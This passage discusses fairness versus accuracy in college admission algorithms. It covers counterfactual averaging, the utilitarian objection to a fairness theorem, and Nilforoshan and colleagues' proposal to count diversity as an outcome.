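Research on the trade-off between fairness and accuracy takes the fairness requirement as given and looks for the most accurate predictor that meets it. The 2024 method, which averages the predictions for a person's actual and counterfactual records, avoids a lottery because different people can have different averages. But if a college has to estimate the counterfactual records from race and test scores, it is deciding on the record alone, and the lottery argument applies again.

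One can also reject the theorem's measure of what is good. The theorem assumes that stakeholders care only about who graduates and which group the students come from, so it leaves out anyone who values equal treatment for its own sake. Tang and colleagues note a common objection to utilitarianism, that it judges consequences without considering how they came about, and this objection also applies to the theorem. The objection is harder to maintain when the group that the fairness standard is meant to protect would get fewer places and fewer degrees.

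Nilforoshan and colleagues would drop the fairness constraint and choose the policy with the best expected results, counting diversity as one of those results. They acknowledge that this is also difficult, because the college would need to estimate how admission changes applicants' chances of graduating, and someone would have to decide how many graduates a more diverse class is worth.
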